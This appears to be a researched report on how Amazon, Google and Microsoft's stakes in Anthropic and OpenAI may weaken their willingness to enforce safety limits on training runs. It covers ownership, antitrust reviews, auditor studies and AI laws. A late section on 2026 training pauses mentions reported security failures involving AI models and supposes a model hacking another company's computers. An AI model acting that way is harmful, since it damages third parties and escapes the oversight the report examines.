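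The companies changed their cloud contract at the same time. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. Six days later OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS.

Amazon became an investor in OpenAI on 27 February 2026, when it promised $50 billion, with $15 billion at the start and $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI in turn added $100 billion over eight years to its AWS contract. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) cites a report that the conditions may include a stock market listing or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined point at which AI could do most work as well as people. OpenAI does not expect to list before 2027.

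New investment dilutes existing shareholders. Siegler assumed that the full round would raise $120 billion and value OpenAI at $850 billion, so the new investors would own about 14%. Existing stakes would shrink by the same proportion, and Microsoft's would fall from 27% to about 23% if it bought nothing. Amazon's first $15 billion would buy 1.8% of the company, and its full $50 billion would buy 5.9%. These estimates may soon be out of date, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking more money in late 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026).

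Microsoft gave up most of its remaining exclusivity in an agreement announced on 27 April 2026. OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud, although they normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer shares its revenue with OpenAI.

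### Conflicting figures for Amazon and Google

Some press accounts say Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and others say about $18 billion. The smaller figure is the sum of the investments listed in Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026): $4 billion in 2023, $4 billion in 2024 and $5 billion in 2026. Infobae adds that Amazon promised up to $20 billion more, but Amazon's quarterly report of 31 July showed only $15.0 billion left to draw, according to AllMind. The larger figure comes from an Amazon quarterly report, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

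The simplest explanation is that Amazon had paid the first $5 billion of the promised $20 billion by the end of July. Its total possible investment is $33 billion in both accounts. NDTV Profit lists $13 billion invested, an option on another $20 billion and up to $15 billion of financing as separate amounts. Together they would make $48 billion, which almost certainly counts some of the money twice.

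The announcement of Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, does not show when Amazon made the extra payment. It lists $15 billion that the hyperscalers had already committed, including $5 billion from Amazon. That $5 billion was probably Amazon's April payment, because Google had promised $10 billion in the same month and the two add up to $15 billion.

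In April Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, with $10 billion paid immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). By October Google had invested about $23 billion and had $20 billion left to provide, Hindustan Times reports. These figures are consistent if Google had invested about $3 billion before 2026 and had paid $10 billion of the conditional money by October. Google then bought $10 billion of shares at the listing. Its contract counts that purchase against the remaining promise, so Google has now invested about $33 billion and may provide up to $10 billion more. Infobae dates the April payment to 2024, apparently by mistake.

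Anthropic must pay Google $121.3 billion for computing, according to the amended prospectus of 2 November. This figure replaces the $114.5 billion given in the version of 26 October. Sean notes that the companies were still amending the contract in October, so Anthropic had probably ordered more capacity. Neither figure includes a further $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay Google and other suppliers for Google's chips between 2028 and 2031.

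### The stakes after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading.

Amazon owns about 14.6% of Anthropic and Google about 13.6%, based on the roughly 13.2 billion shares now issued. Amazon has 1.92 billion shares and Google 1.79 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). The widely reported stakes of 14.7% and 13.7% are slightly too high because they come from a filing made two days before the listing, described in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, and Anthropic then enlarged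 the offering by about 155 million new shares.

The same holdings are close to 11% and nearly 10% on a fully diluted basis, which also counts shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to employees with stock options. These lower percentages are comparable to Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI, which was also a diluted figure.

At the first day's closing price, Amazon's Anthropic shares were worth about $187 billion and Google's about $174 billion. Neither company can sell its shares immediately. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon must hold its shares for between six months and a year.

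Microsoft's stake in Anthropic is much smaller. Siegler estimated it at 1.3% in March, assuming that Microsoft had invested its full $5 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic does not name Microsoft among its large shareholders, so the stake is below 5% even after the private purchase.

### How notes and non-voting shares work

Amazon made much of its investment through convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a fixed price. Its notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. At the lower price, a loan of $1 million becomes about 478,000 shares, worth $39.7 million at the price Anthropic charged investors in November. Amazon therefore gains from a rising share price almost as if it already owned the shares. If Anthropic failed, lenders would normally have a claim on its assets before shareholders did.

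Zvi argues that readers should treat the notes as already converted, but Amazon has converted only some of them. Converting the rest could give it about 1.56 billion more shares, which would raise its stake to 23.8% based on the November filing. At the first day's closing price, Amazon's shares and notes together would be worth about $338 billion, including about $152 billion for the notes.

The rising value of the notes affects both companies' accounts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that Anthropic has to record the increase as a loss because it owes the noteholders something more valuable. This and similar changes in value made up $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026. Amazon records gains on its investment, including $16.8 billion before tax in the first quarter and a $50.5 billion increase in the value of its preferred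 stock in the second. Neither the losses nor the gains involve any payment between the two companies.

Contracts cap Amazon's ownership of Anthropic at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps give Anthropic little lasting protection from a larger stake. Amazon declined to waive its cap before the listing, so many of its notes remain unconverted. Amazon already holds 14.6% of issued shares, so its 12% cap is presumably based on a broader count, such as fully diluted shares.

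Amazon would not gain any votes by converting the rest. Both companies hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as ordinary Class A shares but no votes, except where the law requires them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when the owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

Even if Amazon held ordinary shares, it would have only about a tenth of the votes. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the directors, though Zvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

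The investors can still use money to influence Anthropic's decisions. Amazon's remaining $15 billion is available in instalments of $5 billion, each linked to a target for computing capacity, and Rijo reports that Google can make its funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic might lose some of this money if it deliberately grew more slowly. This threat has weakened, because the conditional $25 billion is about a tenth of what Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in September and the money it raised in November come to together.

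### Income from computing and resale

Anthropic depends heavily on the three clouds for sales. Customers can add Claude to an existing cloud account, and the provider bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales produced 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, up from 11% of a much smaller total in 2023.

Anthropic's fees to all its sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. The prospectus does not break these fees down by provider. If the three clouds received the whole increase, they kept about 35% of what their customers paid for Claude. Their actual share was probably lower, since the total includes fees to other partners.

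Renting computers to Anthropic brings in more. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitments average $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. Its commitment to Amazon makes up about 19% of the roughly $578 billion of future business that AWS had under contract in September. Microsoft's average annual income from its contract will exceed the $5 billion it agreed to invest in Anthropic, so Microsoft has a strong interest in Anthropic's growth despite its small stake.

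Anthropic calls the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns in its prospectus that they may favour their own models. A cloud company that promotes its own model over Claude earns more from each sale it wins, but it may reduce the value of its shares in Anthropic and its income from renting chips to Anthropic.

### What the competition authorities examined

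The UK's Competition and Markets Authority looked at three of these partnerships. It can review a deal as a merger if an investor gains "material influence" over a company's commercial policy or moves from there to a higher level of control, and if the business is large enough in the UK.

The authority dropped the Amazon–Anthropic case on 27 September 2024 because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the companies' combined share of the relevant markets was below the legal minimum. It ended the Google–Anthropic case on 19 November 2024, finding that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

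Its Microsoft–OpenAI decision of 5 March 2025 was less favourable to the investor. The authority concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since moved to actual control, so there was no new merger to investigate. Officials stressed that the decision was about their powers and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. The European Commission had concluded in June 2024 that Microsoft did not have lasting control of OpenAI.

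The main reason for dropping the Amazon case probably no longer applies. The UK turnover threshold is now £100 million, and at its third-quarter rate of revenue Anthropic would pass that within a year if 1% of its sales were in the UK. The authority would still need a recent deal to review and evidence that it gave Amazon material influence, which may be hard to show because Amazon has no votes. Under UK guidance, the authority may examine shareholdings of 15% or more. Google's stake is capped at 14.99%, just below that level, though this could be a coincidence.

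A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report on the same three partnerships, published on 17 January 2025, found that the cloud companies had received large financial interests and, in some cases, rights to consultation, some control or exclusive terms. Developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The staff warned that these arrangements could limit other companies' access to computing power and skilled engineers, make it harder for developers to change provider, and give the providers sensitive information that competitors lacked. They did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

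The US Justice Department went further in its case over Google's search monopoly. In November 2024 it asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments, which would have included its stake in Anthropic. The department withdrew the request in March 2025 and asked for advance notice of future investments instead. The authorities seem to have published no formal decision on Amazon's later investment in OpenAI or on the larger stakes that followed Anthropic's listing. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its links with the cloud companies could attract further scrutiny.

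### Control, competition and safety

These reviews imply that the providers cannot rely on their shares to make a developer safer. Amazon cannot vote for a safety test at Anthropic or replace directors who refuse to run one. To require one, it would have to use its cloud contract or its physical control of the machines.

An investor without votes may still be powerful. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to employees who wanted to follow him, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days. The episode shows that a provider can help overturn a board's decision, but it is poor evidence that a provider would press a developer to be more careful.

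The UK authority's legal test concerned commercial policy, so it had no reason to ask whether Microsoft used its influence to make OpenAI's models safer. The authority treated OpenAI's growing freedom to use other clouds as evidence that Microsoft did not control the company. That freedom is good for competition, but it can weaken oversight because any threat by Microsoft to withhold computing power becomes less effective.

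The FTC staff's concern about sensitive information creates a similar difficulty. A provider needs some of that information to check a training run, so a competition authority that restricted access to it could also limit what the provider can verify.

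## How investment affects willingness to enforce

Amazon, Google and Microsoft would each put money at risk by stopping a training run at Anthropic, and Amazon and Microsoft have similar interests in OpenAI. This gives them a motive to be lenient, though they may not act on it. Studies of pollution auditors and credit-rating agencies suggest that private gatekeepers become more lenient when their income depends on the companies they check. There is much less evidence about cloud providers themselves, and most of it concerns Microsoft.

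### The provider's calculation

Suppose a provider learns that a training run may be dangerous, and its contract allows it to suspend the customer. If it considers only money, it will act when:

**expected liability avoided + expected reputational loss avoided > cloud income lost + resale income lost + fall in the value of its stake**

An expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of a $50 billion court judgment is an expected loss of $500 million. The provider would bear the cost of enforcement within months, but the harm it was trying to prevent might never happen, and the provider might escape blame if it did.

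Anthropic, for example, has promised to pay Amazon $110 billion for computing by 2036, an average of $11 billion a year.

Amazon's stake is worth much more than those payments. Amazon would own about 3.48 billion Anthropic shares if it converted all its notes, Asianet Newsable reports. The share price fell to $87.59 on 20 November, the second day of trading, according to AktienCheck's *Amazon Aktie* (2026). At that price, the full holding is worth about $305 billion. If a suspension lowered the price by 5%, Amazon would lose $15.2 billion, or $8.5 billion counting only the shares it already holds.

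Resale income is harder to estimate. Anthropic's revenue was about $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and about 44% of it came through the three clouds, according to AktienCheck's *Amazon-Aktie* (2026). If the clouds kept 35% of those sales and Amazon received a third of that amount, Amazon would earn about $2.3 billion a year. Both shares are assumptions, and 35% is probably too high.

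Suspending Anthropic would cost Amazon $28.5 billion in a year's cloud payments, a year's resale fees and the fall in the value of its stake. That is about 1% of Amazon's market value of $2.79 trillion in mid-November. If Amazon were certain that inaction would lead to a scandal costing it more than 1% of its value, it would have a financial reason to suspend Anthropic. If it saw only a one-in-ten chance of a scandal, the scandal would have to cost more than 10%.

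The real cost to Amazon of a suspension could be much lower. Anthropic might still owe its minimum payments, and Amazon could rent the chips to someone else while computing power is scarce. Customers could also keep using the existing Claude models while training is halted. Amazon's stake in Anthropic would then be its main reason for leniency.

Any estimate of how far the share price would fall is a guess. Anthropic disclosed a month-long training pause in its October filing, and investors still paid $83 a share in November, above the company's marketed range of $70 to $78. They might have paid more without the pause, and a suspension by a supplier would probably alarm them more than a voluntary pause. Still, the sale suggests that a short interruption need not do lasting damage.

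The value of Amazon's holding also swings widely for reasons unrelated to enforcement. Between the close on 19 November and the lower price the next day, its full holding lost about $33 billion in value, more than twice the loss in the example. But executives may find it harder to accept a loss they caused themselves, especially when it affects their quarterly results. Amazon's large gains on Anthropic in the first half of the year did not recur in the third quarter, and its net profit fell to $20.7 billion, according to AktienCheck's *Amazon-Aktie vor dem Anthropic-Börsengang* (2026).

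The balance between rent and investment differs from one provider to another:

| | Minimum cloud payments from Anthropic, yearly average | Cost of a 5% fall in Anthropic's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $11.0 billion | $15.2 billion with all its notes, $8.5 billion without |
| Google | $16.5 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Microsoft | $6.7 billion | About $1 billion |

The figure for Microsoft assumes that it still owns the 1.3% of Anthropic estimated in March. It starts from the fully diluted value of about $1.75 trillion that *Anthropic-Aktie*, an article on the German financial site finanzen.net, gives for Anthropic's first day of trading, and adjusts for the next day's fall. On these numbers, Microsoft stands to lose much more from Anthropic leaving as a customer than from a drop in Anthropic's shares.

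### Investor, supplier, reseller and rival

A cloud provider that has invested in a developer has a reason to avoid a public dispute with it, even if it rents out no chips. A dispute could delay the developer's next model or frighten other shareholders, and either would make the provider's stake less valuable.

A cloud provider wants to keep collecting rent from the developers that use its computers, which can make it lenient even if it owns no shares in those developers. A neocloud that earned most of its income from one developer might go bankrupt if that developer left, while Amazon would survive. Selling the providers' stakes in developers would therefore leave an important conflict of interest in place.

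A cloud provider's interest as a reseller matters more once a model is finished, because the provider loses its fee if it withdraws the model from sale. Anthropic's dependence on these sales may be declining. Sales through cloud providers made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and the nine-month figures imply about 40% in the third quarter.

Rivalry can instead make a provider more willing to enforce. A provider with its own models may gain customers when a competitor's training stops, whether or not the stop improves safety. Enforcement is probably most likely to be too harsh where the provider competes with the developer, owns little of it and can easily rent the chips to others. SpaceX fits this description better than Amazon does, although dropping Anthropic would cost it a large part of its revenue.

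A company can have several of these interests at once, and they can conflict. *IPO Anthropic обнажило финансовую зависимость технологических гигантов друг от друга*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, points out that Google gains from Anthropic's success through its shares and cloud sales but also strengthens a competitor to its own Gemini models. The article adds that owning shares in a competitor doesn't prove that a company deliberately avoids competing with it. Similarly, owning shares in an AI developer doesn't prove that a cloud provider deliberately avoids enforcing rules against it.

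A provider that trains its own models has to police itself. If Google cancelled a Gemini model, it would lose all the income from that model, while a provider that only rented computing power to a developer or resold its model would lose just the rent or resale fee. Google would also face any legal claims directly, so its expected liability would be higher than that of a provider renting out computing power, and it might stop a dangerous run for that reason. But an outside developer would probably protest if a provider applied a stricter rule to it than to the provider's own models, whereas people outside Google might never learn that it had ignored a warning about Gemini.

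### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on paid gatekeepers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditors.

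Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently saving money by not measuring the pollution, even though the existing rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could cancel the certification of auditors who filed false reports.

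The researchers studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half to a new audit system. Each of these plants got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated 20% of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

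Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading below the limit.

The same audit firms were more truthful where the plant did not choose or pay them, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing more honest auditors. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second, and the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself.

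Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group about six months after the last audits, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Auditors with a fixed fee might still have taken bribes if nobody had checked their work, and auditors who faced checks might still have favoured plants that could rehire them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that selling its shares in a developer would alone make a cloud provider enforce strictly.

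### Credit-rating agencies and where the comparison fails

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower often pays for the rating, which gives the agency a reason to be generous. Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of the problem.

Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by borrowers seemed to have more business at stake. A conflict of interest should produce this pattern, while a difference in methods alone would not obviously do so.

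Griffin and Tang studied one credit rating agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, investments that bundle many loans together and lost heavily in the 2008 financial crisis. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these investments more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the differences between the teams predicted later downgrades. So the agency employed people who could see the problem, but its published ratings did not fully reflect what they knew.

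These studies support the claim that fees can influence a gatekeeper, but none tests the effect of ownership. The auditors in Gujarat owned no part of the factories they audited. An owner may be more lenient because it profits from the company's growth, or stricter because it loses money if the company fails.

Cloud providers also do a different job from Gujarat's auditors, who could falsely certify that a polluting plant met the rules. A cloud provider doesn't certify models, so its most likely failure is to ignore warning signs or do nothing about them. Gujarat also had numerical pollution limits and a regulator that punished violations. If Amazon discovered a worrying training run, it would often have no legal limit to compare it with and no regulator to report it to.

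Market power might make providers less lenient than auditors. A factory could replace a strict auditor for a few hundred dollars, whereas Anthropic would need months or years to replace Amazon. Amazon is therefore less likely than an auditor to lose its customer by being strict. But it also has far more money at stake in the relationship, so the comparison doesn't clearly show which would be more lenient.

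### The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint review process in 2021. Their Deployment Safety Board would review any model that reached an agreed level of capability before the model was first released or used in a product. Microsoft (2023) described the arrangement in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit and said the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Staff from both companies documented the risks and the tests they had run. Microsoft then reviewed its own products separately.

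The investor had a formal role in safety decisions years before any law required one. However, the board reviewed model releases and seems to have had no power over training runs. It also relied on both companies to bring it their plans.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval.

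The unapproved additions are mild evidence that the joint board did not automatically approve everything it received. It may have rejected them, or it may not have decided yet. The account does not show whether Microsoft's members were the cautious ones.

The Indian test reflects less well on Microsoft. If Hagey is right, Microsoft skipped a check on OpenAI's models that it was supposed to help carry out. Fortune (2023) reported that people in India appeared to have used Microsoft's Bing chatbot months before its public launch. According to Semafor, Microsoft said in 2023 that its tests in India had used earlier models. That statement does not necessarily contradict Hagey's account, because the two may concern different tests.

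Microsoft may also have ignored a warning from OpenAI before the launch. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned of the risks of putting its unreleased model into Bing. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, maintained that the company had thoroughly assessed the technology.

Microsoft reportedly resisted caution in both episodes. It was acting mainly as the maker of a search engine that competed with Google's, and its stake in OpenAI may have had little influence. The episodes are better evidence of how a provider polices its own products than of how it treats a customer.

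### Microsoft and the November 2023 board crisis

Fortune (2025) attributes Altman's dismissal on 17 November 2023 to concerns about his leadership and communication with the board, particularly about AI safety. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, explained the company's role in Altman's return when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft prepared a backup plan within 24 hours to take OpenAI's executives and many of its staff into an organisation Microsoft controlled. Nadella feared the employees would leave en masse, which he said would have been "bad for OpenAI, and obviously bad for Microsoft".

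Microsoft had good reason to worry, since it had committed $10 billion to OpenAI in 2023 alone (Quartz, 2026). Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken a "massive dependency" on OpenAI. According to GeekWire, he explained that the company could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams.

Microsoft executives also discussed possible new directors with Altman, although the company had no vote on who would oversee its partner. According to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*, Nadella acknowledged that he had opposed Diane Greene, a former Google executive, because of her ties to that competitor.

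Microsoft resisted the OpenAI board's decision to replace Sam Altman as chief executive, and its investment was clearly one reason. But nobody was asking Microsoft to stop a dangerous model. Nadella also testified that the directors had never explained the dismissal to him, so Microsoft could hardly weigh a safety concern against its financial interests.

The crisis does not show that Microsoft acted as it did because it held shares in OpenAI. A customer that had built its products on OpenAI's models would have feared losing the staff just as much. Nadella's testimony is not neutral either, since Musk was also suing Microsoft, and Microsoft benefited from appearing to have rescued OpenAI from chaos.

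### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. These pauses are more relevant here than the Bing launch or Altman's dismissal because they concerned training, and both developers rented computing power from their own investors.

Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's October filing revealed the month-long pause and security failures involving four AI models. The pause alone doesn't show whether Amazon, one of Anthropic's suppliers, asked for it, demanded it, argued against it or learned of it afterwards. The same is true of Microsoft's role in OpenAI's pause. Counting these pauses for or against a provider would require knowing who first proposed them and whether the provider threatened to suspend service.

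If Anthropic's take-or-pay terms applied during its pause, it owed Amazon for the computing capacity whether or not it used it. Amazon then had little reason to resist the pause to protect its rental income, though it might still have worried about the value of its stake in Anthropic.

The security failures could be more revealing. If a model broke into another company's computers, the provider could have invoked its ban on hacking. But it might have had a good reason not to intervene, because a developer that reports an incident promptly and stops the affected work has already done most of what a suspension would achieve. A case where the developer wanted to continue would be a harder test of the provider's willingness to enforce its rules.

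### Why an investor might want caution

An investor also loses money if the developer causes a disaster. If Anthropic's share price halved from its 20 November price, Amazon's full holding would lose about $152 billion, ten times the loss from a 5% fall.

Suppose enforcement lowers the value of the developer by a fraction *f*. A disaster would lower it by a fraction *d*, and enforcement reduces the chance of a disaster by *p*. A shareholder with a stake worth *V* should support enforcement when:

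***p* × *d* × *V* > *f* × *V***

The size of the stake cancels out because it appears on both sides. With *f* at 5% and *d* at 50%, the shareholder should want enforcement if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than 10 percentage points, whether the stake is worth $1 billion or $300 billion. A larger stake makes the provider pay more attention to the share price, but this could favour either caution or speed, so it does not in itself make the provider more lenient.

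But the share price reflects only the losses that reach the developer's owners. If a model helped someone attack a hospital, the patients would bear most of the harm. And a shareholder can't lose more than its shares are worth, however large the disaster. In the example, reducing the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points would not justify the delay for the shareholder, but it might be well worth the delay for the public.

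Amazon has additional reasons for caution. It has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI and sells AI services to many other companies, so an accident that turned the public or lawmakers against AI could hurt several of its businesses. While the temporary ban on selling its Anthropic shares lasts, Amazon also can't quietly exit that investment if it learns of a problem.

Investment can also give a cloud provider more information. The Deployment Safety Board let Microsoft examine OpenAI's models before their release, and a cloud provider with no stake might never have had that access. But it is unclear how much of this access came from owning a stake and how much from selling products based on the models. Amazon and Google have no observers on Anthropic's board, so their shares give them less inside information. Microsoft supported government licensing of the most capable models in its 2023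 paper, which would have restricted both OpenAI and itself.

The argument that investors will be cautious is therefore plausible, especially for disasters that would quickly ruin the developer. But neither the joint board nor the 2023 crisis is a clear example of an investor using its influence to stop a dangerous model.

### Telling a conflict of interest from a lack of duty or knowledge

A provider that does nothing about a dangerous run may be protecting its investment in the developer, but it may also have no duty to act or not know that the run is dangerous. These explanations call for different remedies, since selling its shares would not give a provider the legal power or the information it needs to intervene.

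Comparing how Amazon treats developers in which it does and doesn't own shares could help separate a conflict of interest from a lack of duty or knowledge. Duflo and colleagues made a similar comparison in Gujarat, where they studied the same auditors under two systems. The developers would need similar contracts and problems. If Amazon suspended a developer in which it owned no shares but only wrote to Anthropic about the same violation, the difference would point to a conflict of interest. If it took no action against either, a lack of duty or knowledge would be the simpler explanation.

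Researchers could also compare how several hosts treat the same developer, as Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. Anthropic rents from Amazon, which has a large stake in it, and from neoclouds that may have none. If every host saw the same warning signs and only the investors ignored them, their stakes would be a likely reason. But the neoclouds might be lenient too, because they need the revenue.

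Changes over time would also help show whether investment affects enforcement. Amazon may be able to sell some of its Anthropic shares from May 2027. If it reduced its stake and then became stricter with Anthropic under the same contract, the stake had probably influenced its enforcement before. A new safety law in the same year would spoil the test, because Amazon might be responding to the law.

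With so few large providers and frontier developers, these comparisons are unlikely to produce convincing statistics. Internal records would probably reveal more. A message in which a sales executive rejects a security team's recommendation to suspend service because of Anthropic's share price would show that the provider knew and why it did not act. A record showing that nobody had examined the run would suggest ignorance, unless managers had told staff not to look. Nadella's messages about OpenAI's directors became public only because of a lawsuit, and similar records about a training run might also stay private without one.

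## Ways to separate oversight from investment

Proof that a provider was lenient with a developer because it owned shares in that developer would probably emerge only in a lawsuit, long after the training run had ended. Lawmakers can act without waiting for such proof, by removing some decisions from the provider's control or changing its incentives when it makes them. As of early December 2026, the main AI safety laws in Europe and the United States do neither, because they impose duties on developers but not on the companies that host them.

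### Where the law places duties now

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all use training compute to pick out the models that need special care. In the EU Act, "provider" means the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market, not the cloud company.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (amended) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
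| Whom it binds | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market | Whoever trains a frontier model or starts to | As in California | As in California |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest duties | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue threshold | None | Over $500 million for most duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million for most duties |
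| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Duty as a cloud host | None | None | None | None |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing a template and identifies the compulsory audit as Illinois' main addition. Amazon has no duties under any of these laws for a model that Anthropic trains on chips rented from Amazon, because Amazon doesn't train it. Google has duties for Gemini, which it trains itself, but not for a Claude model that Anthropic trains on Google's machines. Owning shares in Anthropic doesn't give either company these duties. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's "affiliates" (AGORA, *California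 SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), but these are companies under common control, and neither Amazon nor Google controls Anthropic.

The laws may still affect hosts through their customers' contracts. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it protects unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", and the EU Act requires developers of the most capable models to secure the physical infrastructure as well. A developer that rents its machines can do this only with the host's help, so it will probably write security terms into the contract. The customer, rather than the state, would enforce those terms.

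Even a theft of model weights by the host's own staff might go unreported, because under SB 53 stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury.

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who is covered. A host's billing records are the obvious way to check. But the department can only recommend changes, and Congress may override the state laws first. A federal package under discussion would "federalize" all three state laws, according to a sponsor's office cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

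### Reporting duties without discretion

A fixed reporting duty would list the facts that trigger a report and leave the provider no discretion. For instance, if a customer was on course to use more than 10²⁶ operations on connected chips, the provider would have to send a public body the customer's name, the number of chips, the dates and the estimated computation, without having to judge whether the model was dangerous. Heim and colleagues compare compute providers with airlines, which must keep passenger records, check identities, including those of valuable customers, and refuse boarding for specified violations.

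A reporting rule that leaves the provider no discretion prevents it from being lenient and lets it tell an angry customer that it had no choice. Reporting would be a small burden for the provider but a larger one for the developer, because officials would learn the developer's plans before its competitors did and might leak them.

Providers would still have some discretion in estimating compute. A provider that wanted to spare a developer could assume low utilisation and keep its estimate just under the threshold. The law could prevent this by requiring providers to assume that every chip ran at full speed. If true utilisation were 40%, providers would then report runs that actually used more than 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and the public body would have to sort through the extra reports. It would also have to fine providers that failed to report, since American banks largely ignored a similar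 duty until the government fined them.

### Suspension by government order

Under this design, the provider could still cut off a customer quickly but would do so for safety reasons only when a public authority ordered it to. A provider that had invested in a developer could no longer protect it, and a provider that competed with its customer, as SpaceX does, could no longer present a commercial decision as a safety measure. Enforcement would be slower because officials need evidence and expertise before they can act, so the law would probably have to let a provider stop an attack in progress without waiting for them.

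The US government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Export controls halted access to two models on 12 June, and Anthropic restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The order concerned finished models, and Anthropic carried it out itself, so it is a precedent for stopping the use of a model but not for making a cloud provider stop a training run.

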